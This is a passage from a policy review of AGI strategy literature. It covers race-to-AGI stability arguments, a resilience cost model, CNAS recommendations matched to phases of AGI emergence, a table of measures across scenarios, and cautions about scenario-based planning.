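Frelinger and Mueller argue that an all-out race to AGI is dangerous because each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, a belief that makes some players aggressive. Their AGI Rideout strategy aims to survive the race rather than win it, so as to keep as many options open as possible however the technology develops.

They draw on the Cold War, when measures such as hiding nuclear missiles in submarines gave both sides less reason to strike first. But planners then knew roughly what a nuclear attack would look like, and it is much harder to prepare for weapons that an AGI hasn't invented yet. If the first-mover advantage is overwhelming, the United States might not be able to withstand it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends a similar mix of restraint, assurance and resilience, in place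 of threats to attack rival projects.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience could also help a country win. He expects AI accidents to be frequent because AI systems act quickly and companies are adding them to networks that are already complicated. The long-run outcome then depends on the benefits of AI minus the damage it does. He compares the race to build advanced AI to a sprint and the years of using it to a marathon. A country that loses the sprint might still win the marathon if it suffers less damage.

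In his illustration, the runner-up starts later and has costs 5 percent lower than the leader's. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and costs the leader 90. The leader gains 10 a year, while the runner-up has costs of 85.5 and gains 14.5. If the runner-up starts two years late, its total gain overtakes the leader's about six and a half years after the leader began. If the leader's costs are instead 102, it loses 2 a year and the runner-up gains 3.1.

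This result depends on costs being almost as large as benefits. If AI costs the leader only 20 a year, the same 5 percent advantage is worth 1 a year, and the runner-up needs 162 years to catch up. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less in that case. For simplicity, he also holds each country's costs constant and gives both countries similar benefits. In Sytsma's economic model, by contrast, an early lead can compound, and a runner-up with slightly fewer accidents might never catch up. Jackson's argument is therefore strongest if AI is dangerous but progress doesn't compound very quickly.

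*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader view. It argues that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way for people and AI systems to coexist that leaves people a meaningful say over their lives, and a global security system stable enough to give countries time to build that arrangement. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the paper as an argument for preserving humanity's ability to choose its own course. It is encouraging that the idea appeals to readers in both the United States and China, but the goals are so general that people who disagree about export controls or a treaty could all accept them.

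The recommendations from CNAS are more specific, and they can be matched to the four phases of AGI's emergence that Stokes describes:

- **Both countries are pursuing AGI:** track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the best systems, and open diplomatic channels with allies and China.
- **One country is on the cusp:** know in advance when and how the United States might intervene to stop China, which CNAS suggests testing in an exercise.
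- **Only one country has AGI:** be ready to reverse engineer or steal the technology if that country is China.
- **Both have AGI:** offer other countries systems that are compatible with democracy, and limit the reach of authoritarian ones.

Some of this work has to start long before the phase when it matters. A government can't improvise a plan to steal AGI, and in Sytsma's model, intervening early works much better than intervening late. If the phases blur together, officials may not know which one they are in. Preparing to stop a rival or steal from one could also damage the diplomacy that CNAS recommends. CNAS argues that Washington can't resolve the tension between rivalry and cooperation by choosing one, so it will have to manage both.

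### Measures that help in several end states

Some measures are worth taking whichever outcome occurs. Players in Robot Insurgency called these "no-regret" responses, and their examples included stronger cyberdefenses for critical infrastructure and military communications. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together experts and two members of Congress to find "no regrets" actions. The participants broadly agreed that the risks don't depend on a single milestone, so the government doesn't need to settle what counts as AGI before it acts.

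Other measures improve the odds of one end state while making another worse.

| Measure | Where it helps | Where it could hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Backup systems and better cyberdefenses | All four end states | Makes sabotage a weaker deterrent |
| Government experts who can test AI models and trace attacks | All four end states | Few drawbacks besides cost |
| A crisis channel with China | Cold War 2, the AGI Coup and both halts | Could create false confidence |
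| Chip export controls | Multilateral Coalition; may delay the Wild Frontier | Mushroom Cloud Computing, by adding to China's fear of falling behind |
| Rapid adoption of AI by government and the armed forces | Both versions of an American gain | The AGI Coup, by making people dependent on AI |
| A secret national sprint | The New '90s | The AGI Coup and Mushroom Cloud Computing |
| A treaty to stop AGI | The AGI Coup and Mushroom Cloud Computing | Gives up possible American gains, and helps an adversary that cheats |

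AI adoption is especially awkward to plan for because reducing one risk can increase another. CIGI's workshop listed both national decline from adopting AI too slowly and the displacement of human decisionmakers from adopting it too much. A government could reduce this tension by adopting AI quickly where people can easily take over again, such as in processing forms, and slowly where they can't, such as in controlling weapons.

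Even a no-regret measure takes money and attention from something else. It may also be too weak for the worst outcomes. Backup generators would help a city recover from a cyberattack, but they wouldn't save a government whose army depended on hostile AI systems. A government that took only the measures everyone agreed on would be well prepared for moderate trouble but not for the extremes that Pavel and colleagues describe.

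### Doubts about scenarios

Schelling warned planners against treating the unfamiliar as improbable. Scenarios can cause the opposite mistake, because a vivid story seems more probable than it is. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave higher estimates, although a break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break from any cause.

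Each detail that makes a scenario more convincing is another thing that has to come true. Both versions of an American gain rest on five premises, from keeping the lead in AI to absorbing the social disruption. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of holding and they were independent, all five would hold only about 33 percent of the time. A reader who found each premise plausible could easily overestimate the chance that all five hold. Planners can guard against this by estimating the chance of each premise separately before they read the scenario.

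A set of scenarios can also miss what matters most to a particular organization. Dewar observes that consultants often write well-researched scenarios that are hard to relate to the client's plans. He recommends basing scenarios on the plan's weakest assumptions. For AGI, that would mean taking a real policy, such as the rules on chip exports, and writing one scenario for each important assumption that might fail. This makes gaps less likely, but it can't reveal an assumption that the planners haven't noticed.

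Noticing the assumption may not be enough either. In late 2000, RAND researchers pointed out to a manufacturing company that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The head of planning agreed that the company should consider a downturn, but the market fell before it had finished doing so.

Dewar admits that no short-term test can prove that a planning method works, and suggests judging it by whether planners find it useful. That is a weak test, since people can enjoy an exercise and learn little from it. A government could do better by recording, when it chooses its signposts, how likely each one seems to appear by a given date. After a few years, it could compare those estimates with what happened.
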